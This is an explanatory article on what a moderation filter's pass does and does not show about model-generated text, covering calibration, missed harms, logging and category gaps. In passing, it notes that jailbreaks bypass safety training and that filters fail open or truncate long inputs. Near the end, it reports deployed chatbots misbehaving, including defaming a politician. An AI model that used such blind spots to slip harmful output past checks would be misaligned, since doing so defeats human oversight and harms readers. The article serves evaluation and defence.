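# What a safety moderation filter does and does not establish about the harmlessness of model-generated text

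## What a moderation filter does and what a pass means

A moderation filter is a classifier that scores text against a list of harm categories, such as hate, violence or self-harm, and flags or blocks whatever exceeds a threshold. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer such filters for posts on social platforms and for text written by language models. Researchers who generate a dataset with a language model often run it through one of these filters before releasing it, and describe what is left as free of harmful content.

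Suppose a team generates 100,000 short texts, deletes the 2,780 that a moderation filter flags, and wants to call the other 97,220 harmless. Whether it can do so depends on what happened to each text. The phrase "we used the provider's filter" doesn't specify this, because people use it for at least three different things.

### Refusals, built-in filters and moderation endpoints

A language model trained for chat declines some requests itself, without a separate classifier. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around this training, reliably bypass it even in well-aligned models. When the model refuses, the refusal enters the dataset as another text, and when it complies, nothing has checked the result. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for its Gemini models, gives "the model's inherent safety" as the reason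 additional filters are off by default. A team that generates text under those defaults and credits "Google's filter" may be describing little more than the model's training.

A built-in filter is a separate classifier that the provider runs alongside its own model and can use to block text. In Azure OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classification models check both the prompt and the completion (the text the model writes in reply). If they block the prompt, the request fails with an error. If they block the completion, the response normally comes back without content and with a field that gives the content filter as the reason. A team using such a filter never sees the blocked texts, so its 100,000 texts would all be ones that passed.

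A moderation endpoint only returns scores and flags for the text a caller submits, and the caller decides what to do with them. OpenAI also lets developers request these scores together with a generated answer, and explains in its moderation guide that in that case "The model still generates normally." A text flagged for violence therefore stays in the dataset until the team's own code removes it. Guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, work in much the same way when a team runs them on finished text. The invented team used an endpoint, so it knows that the filter flagged 2,780 texts.

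### From text to score to flag

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* gives an example in which the input is the sentence "I want to kill them!" and a photograph of a crowd in a street. The endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Violence gets 0.99, threatening harassment 0.63, plain harassment 0.30, violent illicit behaviour 0.24, illicit behaviour 0.23 and hate 0.01, and the other seven score lower. The endpoint also flags violence and threatening harassment as "true" and the other eleven categories as "false". The overall flag is "true".

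The moderation endpoint converts scores into flags using cutoffs that OpenAI's guide does not list. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user reports that the endpoint flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35, and another replies that the cutoffs are unpublished and are not 0.5. These claims are anecdotal, but OpenAI's example does not contradict them. A team that wants to know its threshold has to set its own and apply it to the raw scores.

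Guard models arrive at a score by another route, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out. A guard model answers by generating a word, typically "safe" or "unsafe". Before it does so, it assigns every possible next word a raw number called a logit. The score keeps only the logits of the two answer words, a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", and rescales them so that they sum to one:

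score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the text when a is larger than b. A score of 0.02 means that a is about 3.9 less than b. The score compares two candidate words in the model's vocabulary, and it would take empirical testing to find out whether it also indicates how often texts with that score are harmful.

Microsoft's filter instead rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity. Microsoft's default safety policies block text rated medium or high, so text rated low passes. Microsoft defines the low level as "Mild harmful material", and one of its sample texts for that level is the claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and does children no harm. Under the default settings, this text would reach the team as passed even though the classifier had rated it mildly harmful.

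The probability that text is harmful is different from the severity of the harm. A crude insult is almost certainly offensive but not very serious, while an ambiguous passage about chemicals may have a small chance of being very serious. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, customers of the company's cloud service can block text based on probability alone or on both probability and severity. A "low" rating from one provider may therefore not mean the same thing as a "low" rating from another.

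The flag also depends on what else the team submits. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one, and had several guard models classify the response. With the harmful prompts, the share of responses classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It barely changed for two guards that use a separate template for judging responses. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a text also shifts guard scores, and more so in smaller models.

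### Why a score of 0.02 is not a 2% chance of harm

A score works as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of texts scored 0.02 are harmful, about 30% of texts scored 0.3 are harmful, and so on. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence (a harm score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence in "safe"), find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts.

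Lek and colleagues measured the calibration error of thirteen guard models on seven datasets. The average error ranged from 8.75 percentage points, for their own model, to 25.8. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was off by 3.4 points on one collection of model responses and by 27.1 on another, so a team cannot assume that a published calibration figure for its filter holds for its own texts. Good ranking also does not guarantee accurate probabilities. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranked harmful texts above harmless ones better than any other model in the comparison, but its average error was still 13.8 points.

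Some filters do much better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard with an error of 4.3 points. It also examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and 99.8% of that guard's scores are zero or one. A score of 0.00 from such a guard gives the verdict but very little information about how doubtful the case was.

These error figures cannot simply be added to a score. An average error of 13 points does not turn 0.02 into 0.15, because the error may lie mostly elsewhere on the scale. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives a better idea of the size of the problem. It tested moderators on seven benchmarks in which about half the texts are harmful. Hu corrected six general-purpose language models, used as moderators, by temperature scaling, which converts a score to log-odds and divides the result by a fixed number fitted separately for each model.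 The best-fitting numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 2.7 raises a raw score of 0.02 to about 0.19, and dividing by 9.0 raises it to about 0.39. The raw scores of all six models were therefore far too close to 0 or 1. Dedicated guards were better calibrated on average, with an error of about 13 points on data that did not overlap with their training data, against 20.5 for the general models.

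The score can also overstate the risk when harmful texts are rarer in use than in testing. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, and a team applies it to a collection in which only 1% are. In the test set, a text that scores 0.02 has a 1 in 50 chance of being harmful. If the harmful and harmless texts in the collection otherwise resemble those in the test set, Bayes' rule gives a text with the same score there a chance of roughly 1 in 4,900.

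OpenAI describes the scores of its current moderation model as calibrated, and designed them to represent the probability that content violates "the relevant policies". Those policies are OpenAI's category definitions, which may not match the harms a particular team is worried about. OpenAI's guide defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so threatening harassment cannot be more probable than harassment. Yet the scores in the worked example were 0.63 for threatening harassment and 0.30 for harassment, and the two illicit categories show the same inversion by a small margin. Perhaps the people who labelled the training data treated the categories as mutually exclusive, but then the scores are not probabilities of the categories as the guide defines them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well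 the scores rank texts in each category but gives no calibration error, so it does not settle whether the scores are calibrated.

A reasonably good filter's scores still rank texts by likelihood of harm within a category, so a text that scores 0.02 is less likely to be harmful than one that scores 0.4. This fits OpenAI's guide, which recommends treating moderation scores as "signals for your application's policy" and warns against using them as an automatic decision to block, partly because a refusal can trigger a flag merely by discussing something harmful.

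Better calibration would not support the invented team's claim. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of Hu's six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no flags, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. One of the models, OLMo-2-7B, had the lowest calibration error of the five that Hu ranked but missed the largest share of harmful texts, 54%.

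### The two kinds of error

A filter can flag a harmless text or pass a harmful one. The table shows how this might look for the invented team, assuming we know whether each text is actually harmful.

| Invented example | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 (false positives) | 2,780 |
| Passed | 200 (false negatives) | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

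A false negative is a harmful text that the filter passes, and there are 200 in this example. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Prevalence is the share of harmful texts before any filtering, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Hu calls one minus recall the miss rate and the false positive rate the false-alarm rate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, uses "under-moderation" for a high rate of false negatives and "over-moderation" for a high false positive rate.

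Accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for these figures. If 1% of the texts were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and would let through every harmful text.

The team sees only the right-hand column, which shows that the filter flagged 2,780 texts and passed 97,220. These totals would be the same whether the filter had caught all the harmful texts or had missed thousands of them and flagged mostly harmless ones. To tell these cases apart, the team needs evidence from outside the filter's output, such as measured recall on similar texts or human review of the texts that passed.

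### Filtered text and verified text

"Filtered" means that someone applied a procedure to a text, while "verified" means that a person read the text and judged it against a written definition of harm. A filter can pass text that a person would reject. In one of Hu's examples, human annotators rated the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" toxic, though it contains no slur. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B passed it. With OLMo as the filter, the sentence would enter a dataset as filtered text, and a person checking that dataset would remove it.

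Because filters learn from human labels, a pass could count as a second-hand human judgement, although the people who labelled the training data never saw the text in question. A pass lowers the chance that a text is harmful whenever the filter flags harmful texts more often than harmless ones. How much it lowers that chance depends on the filter's recall and false positive rate for texts of this kind, neither of which can be inferred from the pass alone.

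Human judgement also has limits. The annotators behind Hu's example rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu left out those rated 3, presumably because they were neither clearly toxic nor clearly non-toxic. Two careful readers may disagree about such a text, or one of them may be tired. Still, when someone has verified a text, they have applied a definition to it, so a critic can dispute the verdict by pointing to the words.

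A pass means only that this classifier, at this threshold, did not flag this text. Even that assumes the filter ran, and Azure OpenAI returns completions unfiltered when its filter is down. The invented team can therefore describe its 97,220 remaining texts only as filtered. If a team member reads 500 of them against a written definition of harm and finds nothing harmful, those 500 are verified. The sample may suggest something about the other 96,720, but they are still only filtered.

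## Confirm that the filter ran and record its settings

Before the hypothetical team counts 97,220 passes, it needs to know that a filter was on, that every text got a result, and that each result covered the whole text. The provider's responses contain most of this information, so the team should save them in full, not just the generated text.

### Was a filter on?

Authors often report using a provider's API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model, but this does not imply that any content filter was on.

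The Gemini API's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google leaves them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but it blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, whatever the settings.

In an earlier version of the guide, Google set every category to "Block some" by default, which stops content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google later made "Block none" the default for its newer stable models. A script with no safety settings could therefore have run with filters at first and without them after its authors switched to a newer model. Google's cloud guide is also inconsistent about the default. It lists Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but further down the same page it labels blocking at medium and above as the default. A team can avoid relying on defaults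 by setting every threshold itself and saving the request. The cloud service returns no safety ratings when the filter is off, so a response without ratings may mean the filter was off.

Azure OpenAI, by contrast, filters both the prompts and the completions of text models by default for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and only approved customers can switch this off. Hosted agents, which are customers' own programs running on Microsoft's platform, are an exception. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, such an agent runs without a guardrail if its definition omits the `rai_config` setting. Microsoft's general overview instead describes agents as inheriting the underlying model's guardrail, perhaps because it covers a different kind of agent. A team can check by retrieving the agent's definition and looking for a policy name under `rai_config`.

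*Moderation & Guardrailing*, from the French model developer Mistral, explains that Mistral's guardrails run only when a developer adds them and check only the input. A team could truthfully report that it had turned them on and still have no check on the model's output, unless it also sent that output to Mistral's moderation endpoint. OpenAI's inline moderation, which returns scores together with a generated answer, also runs only on request.

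So "we used the API" is decent evidence that a general content filter ran if the model was an ordinary Azure OpenAI text model, but poor evidence for the other services described here. Microsoft suggests testing the filter directly by sending a prompt that should trigger it and looking for the `content_filter` code in the reply. A moderation endpoint can be tested the same way, with a text that it should flag. One such test shows only that the filter was on for that category at that moment, so it is worth repeating at the end of a long run.

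### Did every text get a result?

A filter that is switched on can still fail. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without it (engineers call this failing open). The response still has the success status code, 200, and an ordinary `finish_reason` such as "stop". Only the `content_filter_results` field shows the failure, with an error object containing the message "The contents are not filtered".

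Looking for that error is necessary but not enough, because a response may lack the field altogether. One of Microsoft's examples of a response that passed every filter contains no moderation details. Microsoft returns these details in all cases from version 2024-02-01 of the interface, and in preview versions since June 2023. The team should therefore check that each completion has a severity rating and the entry `"filtered": false` for each category.

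OpenAI's inline moderation returns separate results for the prompt and the answer, and OpenAI warns that either can contain an error instead of scores. Most of its sample programs stop when the results are missing or are of the type "error". A script that checks only whether the text was flagged could count a missing result as a pass. If the invented team's script had done this and moderation had failed on 1,500 requests, all 1,500 texts would have entered the dataset as passed. At the team's overall flag rate of 2.78%, a working filter would have flagged about 42 of them.

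That estimate assumes that errors occur at random, which they may not. Long texts could time out more often than short ones, and an outage may happen while a team is generating texts on one subject. Resubmitting the unscored texts is better than assuming that they resemble the scored ones.

Mistral lets developers set `block_on_error` to true, so that a failure of the moderation service blocks the request and returns an error that includes the cause. The team is then left with a missing text, which is easier to notice than an unfiltered one.

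### Did the result cover the whole text?

A filter can stop a text midway. When Azure OpenAI streams a response, it sends the text in pieces as the model writes, until the filter detects something. By then the team may have saved the earlier pieces. In rare cases, Azure OpenAI returns part of a longer response even without streaming. A `finish_reason` of `content_filter` identifies these fragments. When one request asks for several completions, each has its own `finish_reason`, and one may be cut short while the others are complete.

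A team that counts only errors will miss some of the responses that a classifier interrupted. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, an interrupted response arrives as a success, with partial text and `stop_reason: "refusal"`, and in a batch job its status is "succeeded". The partial text may be only a harmless opening sentence, but a team should not count it as passed, because it comes from an answer that the classifier rejected. Anthropic also recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. A team that does so needs to record which model wrote each text.

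Streaming also affects when the verdict arrives. OpenAI sends moderation scores only after the full output is available, so a script that saves the pieces and disconnects early will have text without scores. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each piece back until the scan finishes, and an asynchronous alternative. In 2023 Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter that returns text immediately. With asynchronous filtering, text can reach the team before the verdict does, so the team's script has to wait for the verdict and delete whatever the filter rejects.

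Some filters score only the beginning of a text. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. It would have ignored 83% of a 3,000-character story. A team can test its own filter by adding a sentence that the filter reliably flags to the end of a long harmless text. If the filter doesn't flag the combined text, it may have cut off the end, or the harmless part may have diluted the score. Submitting long texts in shorter pieces helps in both cases.

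A filter may also skip some of the text involved in tool calls, which are requests that a model makes to outside software such as a search engine. Transcripts of AI agents contain many of them. OpenAI's moderation covers the arguments that the model passes to a tool and the output that comes back, when these appear in the conversation. It does not cover the tool's name, its description, or the schemas that specify the format of its inputs and of the model's response. This hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, because the developer wrote those parts. But if a team has a model invent tools for a training dataset, no filter will have scored the generated descriptions. On Azure, Microsoft scans tool calls and tool responses only for agents, in a preview feature, and only where the guardrail includes controls for them. In either case, the team can extract the unscanned strings and submit them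 to a moderation endpoint as plain text.

### Blocked prompts are missing data

When a built-in filter blocks a prompt, the dataset is missing the model's response. Blocked prompts tend to be about violence, sex or self-harm, where a harmful answer was more likely than usual. But we can't tell from the block what the model would have written. It might have refused, or given a sensible answer to a question about suicide prevention.

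If the team makes a claim only about the texts it releases, the missing texts do not affect that claim, though the dataset may cover some subjects thinly. They matter much more for a claim about the model, or about how often prompts of this kind produce harmful text. Suppose, in a variation on the invented example, that the team sends 100,000 prompts through a built-in filter. The filter blocks 3,000 prompts, and readers of all 97,000 resulting texts find 970 harmful ones. The harmful share of the returned texts is 1%. Across all 100,000 prompts, the share could be anywhere from 0.97%, if the model would have answered every blocked prompt harmlessly, to 3.97%, if it would have answered every one harmfully. Reporting 1% for the model assumes that the blocked prompts resemble the others, but the filter singled them out, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

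In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to judge whether posts from the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening, using 3,306 posts in all. They ran three of the models through Azure, whose filter blocked 130 to 138 posts per model in each of the rudeness and intolerance tests, and 255 to 324 per model in the threat test. Google's filter blocked one post in the whole study. The researchers counted every block as a "yes" from the model because they reasoned that the filter and the task had the same aim.

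Counting blocks as positive is reasonable if the question is how well the model and the filter work together, since the post would have been caught either way. It is a doubtful measure of the model itself, because it credits GPT-5 with verdicts that came from Azure's filter. That filter also blocks sexual content, self-harm and suspected jailbreaks, which need not be rude. The study excluded another kind of missing answer, 62 cases in which an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) exceeded the output limit. A missing answer could therefore count as a correct "yes" for a model on Azure but not for an open-weight model. Giving the results with blocks counted as positive and again with blocks left out would show how much this affects the comparison.

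A team that generates text has less justification for filling the gap this way, because its filter checks the prompt and the missing item is the answer. The Bluesky filter at least checked the post that the model was supposed to classify.

Text can also be missing for reasons other than a safety block. Google's cloud service has separate codes for responses it stopped for harmful content, for possible recitation of existing material, and for "other" reasons, and it does not support text generation in all languages. The team should record the code for each missing text, or it may count an unsupported language as harmful content.

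### The filter can change under the same name

In the threat test, the filter blocked different numbers of posts for the three Azure models, although all three received the same posts and instructions. The filter may have blocked some of the models' outputs, or its settings may have differed between runs. Microsoft may also have updated the filter between runs, which can't be checked without a record of versions.

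OpenAI says it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Its guide calls the model `omni-moderation-latest`, which does not identify a version. Mistral gives a similar warning, but its moderation model has a dated name, `mistral-moderation-2603`. Google ties its configurable filters to the Gemini model version and does not update them for released versions, so the exact Gemini version also identifies the filter. AWS identifies a guardrail by a version number or the word "DRAFT", and a draft can presumably change.

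Perspective API's scores for the same text have changed substantially over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The published scores dated from before September 2020, and the new ones from February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.) Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

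Pozzobon and colleagues then used a later version of Perspective to rescore saved outputs from 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that includes a toxicity ranking. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models mostly kept their places. The study does not establish which version of Perspective was closer to human judgement, and the later one may well have been better. But comparing an old score with a new one partly measures the update to Perspective.

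Their advice for benchmarks also suits a team that filters a dataset over weeks or months. The team keeps a fixed control set of texts and rescores it with each new batch. If the control scores change, the team rescores the whole dataset.

After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to repeat an old Perspective score or obtain one for a new text. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will remain active until then and that Jigsaw will not offer direct migration support. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare another filter with Perspective on those snippets. A team whose claims rest on Perspective scores for its own texts has until the end of 2026 to rescore them and record the date.

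### The log to keep

Every prompt or text that the team submitted should appear in the log as blocked, unscored, flagged or passed. If these four counts add up to less than the number submitted, a script has usually dropped something without reporting it.

Thresholds need spelling out, because their names are ambiguous. Microsoft's guardrails overview says that the "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, which makes it the setting that catches the most, yet the same table calls it the least restrictive. An entry such as "blocks medium and high severity" avoids the confusion. (What each severity level lets through is a separate question, about the filter's categories.)

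For the invented team, the finished log might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Filter | Provider's moderation endpoint, run on the finished texts |
| Version or date | Model name as the provider gives it; scored November 3 to 5, 2026; control set unchanged |
| Thresholds | Provider's own flags, cutoffs unpublished; raw scores saved |
| Texts submitted | 100,000, each in full |
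| Errors | 1,500 on the first run; none after resubmission |
| Blocks | No prompts or completions blocked during generation |
| Flags | 2,780, all deleted |
| Passed | 97,220 |

The raw scores for each text are worth keeping along with the flags, so that the team can apply a stricter threshold later without resubmitting the texts. Resubmitted texts might be scored by a different model under the same name.

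## Compare the filter's categories with the harms to be ruled out

A filter can score every text in full and still have no category for a harm the team wants to rule out, such as wrong legal advice or the disclosure of someone's home address. The log then shows an ordinary pass for a text that contains the harm. To find these gaps, the team can make a table with the harms in rows and the filter's categories in columns, and mark a cell wherever the category's published definition includes the harm. If a row has no mark, a pass is almost no evidence about that harm.

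### Start with the harms

It is best to list the harms to be ruled out before reading the filter's documentation, since a team that begins with the filter's categories will probably list little beyond the harms they name. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses, and advises others to begin with a list of harms that fits the actual use. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) recommends asking who suffers the harm, which may be the reader, the person or group that the text describes, the person in whose name the model writes, or society in general. For example, a derogatory stereotype can hurt members of a group who never see the text.

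Published lists of harms help a team find harms it has forgotten to include. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, took most of its 11 categories from a review of earlier lists. Besides hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, its categories include privacy, harmful manipulation, cyber offences, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose the invented team's 100,000 texts are short answers to everyday questions, some about health, money and the law. The team's table should then have rows for bad advice as well as abuse.

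### The table for OpenAI and Azure

OpenAI's endpoint has 13 categories and Azure OpenAI's default filter has four harm categories, so a table with one column per category would need 17 columns. The table below instead has one column per filter and names the matching categories in the cells. It follows the definitions that OpenAI and Microsoft publish.

| Possible harm | OpenAI's 13 categories | Azure's four default harm categories |
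|---|---|---|
| Insults or threats against a person | harassment, harassment/threatening | hate and fairness, violence |
| Attacks on an ethnic, religious or similar group | hate, hate/threatening | hate and fairness |
| Text that promotes, plans or explains self-harm | self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions | self-harm |
| Sexual content | sexual, sexual/minors | sexual |
| Depictions of violence or injury | violence, violence/graphic | violence |
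| Instructions for a violent crime | illicit/violent | violence |
| Instructions for a non-violent crime | illicit | none |
| Instructions for drastic weight loss | self-harm/instructions, if they encourage an eating disorder | self-harm, but "low" passes |
| A stereotype in a single text | hate, if the text expresses or promotes hate | hate and fairness, but "low" passes |
| Stereotypes spread over many texts | none | none |
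| False medical or legal advice | none | none |
| Other misinformation | none | none |
| Defamation | none | none |
| Private data | none | none (separate detector, not on by default) |
| Copied articles, lyrics or code | none | none (separate detectors, on by default) |
| A reply that overlooks a reader in danger | none | none |

OpenAI's example of illicit content is a phrase about how to shoplift, which none of Azure's four categories covers. A team that switched from OpenAI's endpoint to Azure's filter would lose the illicit category without seeing an error.

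A mark means only that the harm falls within the definition. Testing is needed to find out how often the filter misses that kind of harm. A text with a harm listed as "None" may still be flagged if it is also harmful in a way the filter covers. Bad medical advice that tells people to starve themselves may trigger a self-harm category, and a false accusation full of insults may count as harassment. Wrong advice about treating a rash, or the same accusation in polite language, may fit no category.

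Empty rows can matter as much as the filter's errors. Suppose we change the invented example so that the filter has categories for all 1,000 texts counted as harmful, but none for false legal advice, which appears in 300 of the texts counted as harmless. If the filter flags those 300 at the same 2% rate as harmless texts, it catches 6 and passes 294. The number of harmful texts that pass rises from 200 to 494, and recall over all harms falls from 80% to 62%. The team would still see 2,780 flags and 97,220 passes.

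Published comparisons of filters also leave out some harms. To compare moderation systems with different category lists, Tan and colleagues mapped every list onto the same six harms and ignored predictions outside them, such as those for personal information and medical advice. This is a sensible way to compare the systems, but a high score is no evidence of how well a system detects personal information.

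Two filters with different category lists can also disagree even when each applies its own definitions correctly. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for pretraining data with three guard models. The filters missed the categories that the guards flagged most, which were intellectual property, privacy and political speech. Llama Guard, one of the guards, lists intellectual property and privacy as categories, so its flags in those categories partly reflect its list.

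### Harm that passes because Azure rates it low

Under Azure's default setting, text rated low passes even when the classifier works as intended. In Microsoft's published definitions, low in the self-harm category includes seeking or giving instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. In the hate and fairness category, it includes text that displays stereotypes and prejudiced views. If some of the invented team's health answers recommended dangerous diets, Azure could correctly rate them low and still return them.

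Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the service that supplies these classifiers, lists a short insult about the reader's intelligence as harmful content. It counts a rating of low as a correct detection, but an insult with that rating would still pass the filter. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen and warns that the default filter may not block the response.

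Blocking everything rated low would remove these texts, but it would also remove many harmless ones. Microsoft's definition of low includes slurs quoted in research papers, text that defends identity groups, and personal accounts by people seeking professional help for self-harm. The medium level includes historical references to genocide that don't endorse or glorify it, so the default may also block a factual answer to a history question.

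Microsoft also returns severity ratings for text that passes, so a team can read the texts rated low severity instead of guessing what they contain. If the team in the invented example had used Azure, and 1,200 of its passed texts were rated low in at least one category, one person could read them all in 20 hours at a minute each. That person would find the dangerous diets but not the false legal advice, which Azure would most likely rate safe in all four categories.

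### Harms that depend on facts outside the text

Two answers to a tenant who wants to appeal an eviction order could be identical except that one gives a deadline of 10 days and the other gives 30. At least one answer is wrong for this tenant, and relying on it could lead to the loss of their home. The correct deadline depends on where the tenant lives, so a classifier that scores only the wording can't identify the wrong answer.

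Adding a category to a filter does not ensure that the filter can detect that harm. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a guard model, lists 14 categories, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections and specialised advice. Several of the 14 are missing from OpenAI's and Azure's filters. But Meta defines defamation as text that is "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation, and the guard can check claims only against what it learned in training. Meta says that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter a great deal.

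The specialised advice category covers responses that contain financial, medical or legal advice, whether or not the advice is correct, so the guard should flag both eviction answers. The flags could help the invented team pick out texts for a lawyer to read, but deleting every flagged text would remove the correct advice along with the false.

Azure offers a groundedness detector, in preview, that compares a response with source documents the user supplies. It could catch an answer that misstates a statute included in the prompt. It would not help a team that generates answers without sources, and an answer that accurately repeated an outdated statute from the sources would count as grounded even though it was false. Microsoft supports this detector only for streamed responses.

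Private data is easier to detect, because an address or a phone number has a recognisable form. Azure's detector for personal information scans completions for anything that could identify an individual. It is also in preview, and the team has to add it to the filter's settings. Even then, someone has to decide which matches are harmful. A phone number may belong to a government office. The model may also have made the number up, though it could still belong to a stranger.

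### Harms that depend on the reader or on other texts

Some harm exists only in the dataset as a whole. Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harm, which a single output can cause, from distributional harm, which appears only over many outputs. Their example is the phrase "he was a doctor". The phrase is harmless on its own, but a model may be spreading a stereotype if it makes doctors male far more often than not when the prompt leaves the gender open. A filter that scores one text at a time will pass every instance of the phrase.

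Finding this kind of harm requires counting across the whole dataset. If 2,000 of the invented team's texts mentioned a doctor of unspecified gender and 1,800 of them used "he", a short script could detect the imbalance. The team would still have to decide what share it considers acceptable. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, 13 measure distributional harm, so a team need not develop its own method.

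The surrounding conversation can also change whether a text is harmful. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who says they have launched experiments with a bug in them and adds, "They should all be killed." On its own, that remark looks like a call for violence. A reply can also be bad even though it looks harmless. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a child who asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because an adult at home gets angry when she makes mistakes. A reply that only explains volcanoes contains nothing for a filter to flag.

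Egal and Taskin examined 174 category definitions from 17 safety frameworks, including OpenAI's and Azure's. Of the 144 specific enough to classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covers a user who reveals that another person is hurting them. The researchers also sent five invented messages from children to six chatbots, and none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Five messages are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail, and the researchers did not run filters on the replies. The finding about the definitions is stronger because anyone can check it by reading them.

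This row may not matter much for a dataset of single answers, but it could be the most important one for a dataset of conversations with young people. Age also affects the rows that a filter does cover. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a guard for a general audience may be too strict for adults in private settings and dangerously permissive on a platform for young people. A row such as "violence unsuitable for ten-year-olds" is therefore more useful than "violence", and the team may need a stricter threshold to cover it.

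### What filters did with documented failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (April 2025) tested moderation systems on real conversations in which deployed chatbots had misbehaved. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept 68 conversations for which they had credible evidence of what the chatbot wrote. They also made a corrected version of each conversation, editing replies that GPT-4o had drafted.

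Misinformation and fabrication was the largest of the ten hazard categories, with more than a third of incidents. In one case, the chatbot BlenderBot wrongly described a Dutch politician as a terrorist. Replies that did not fit the conversation and cases in which users got a chatbot to depart from its instructions were the next largest categories, each with about a tenth of incidents.

The researchers then ran ten moderation systems on both sets. For comparison, they also ran three general language models with the ten hazard categories in the prompt. The table shows some of the results.

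| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with jailbreak detector | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 29 | 19 |
| LLM Guard, an open-source set of checks | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with RealHarm's categories | 61 | 5 |

The first three, which the paper groups as commercial APIs, detected between 10% and 49% of the failures and flagged almost none of the corrected versions. LLM Guard caught more, but it also flagged 51% of the corrected conversations. (The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, apparently because it divided by all of LLM Guard's flags instead of by the 68 corrected conversations.)

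These detection rates are generous to systems that score single messages, including the three commercial APIs, because a flag on any message in a failed conversation counted as a detection, even if the user had written it. Azure's 33 also includes conversations in which only its jailbreak detector responded to the user's message. Running Azure's four harm categories on the chatbots' replies alone could easily have caught fewer.

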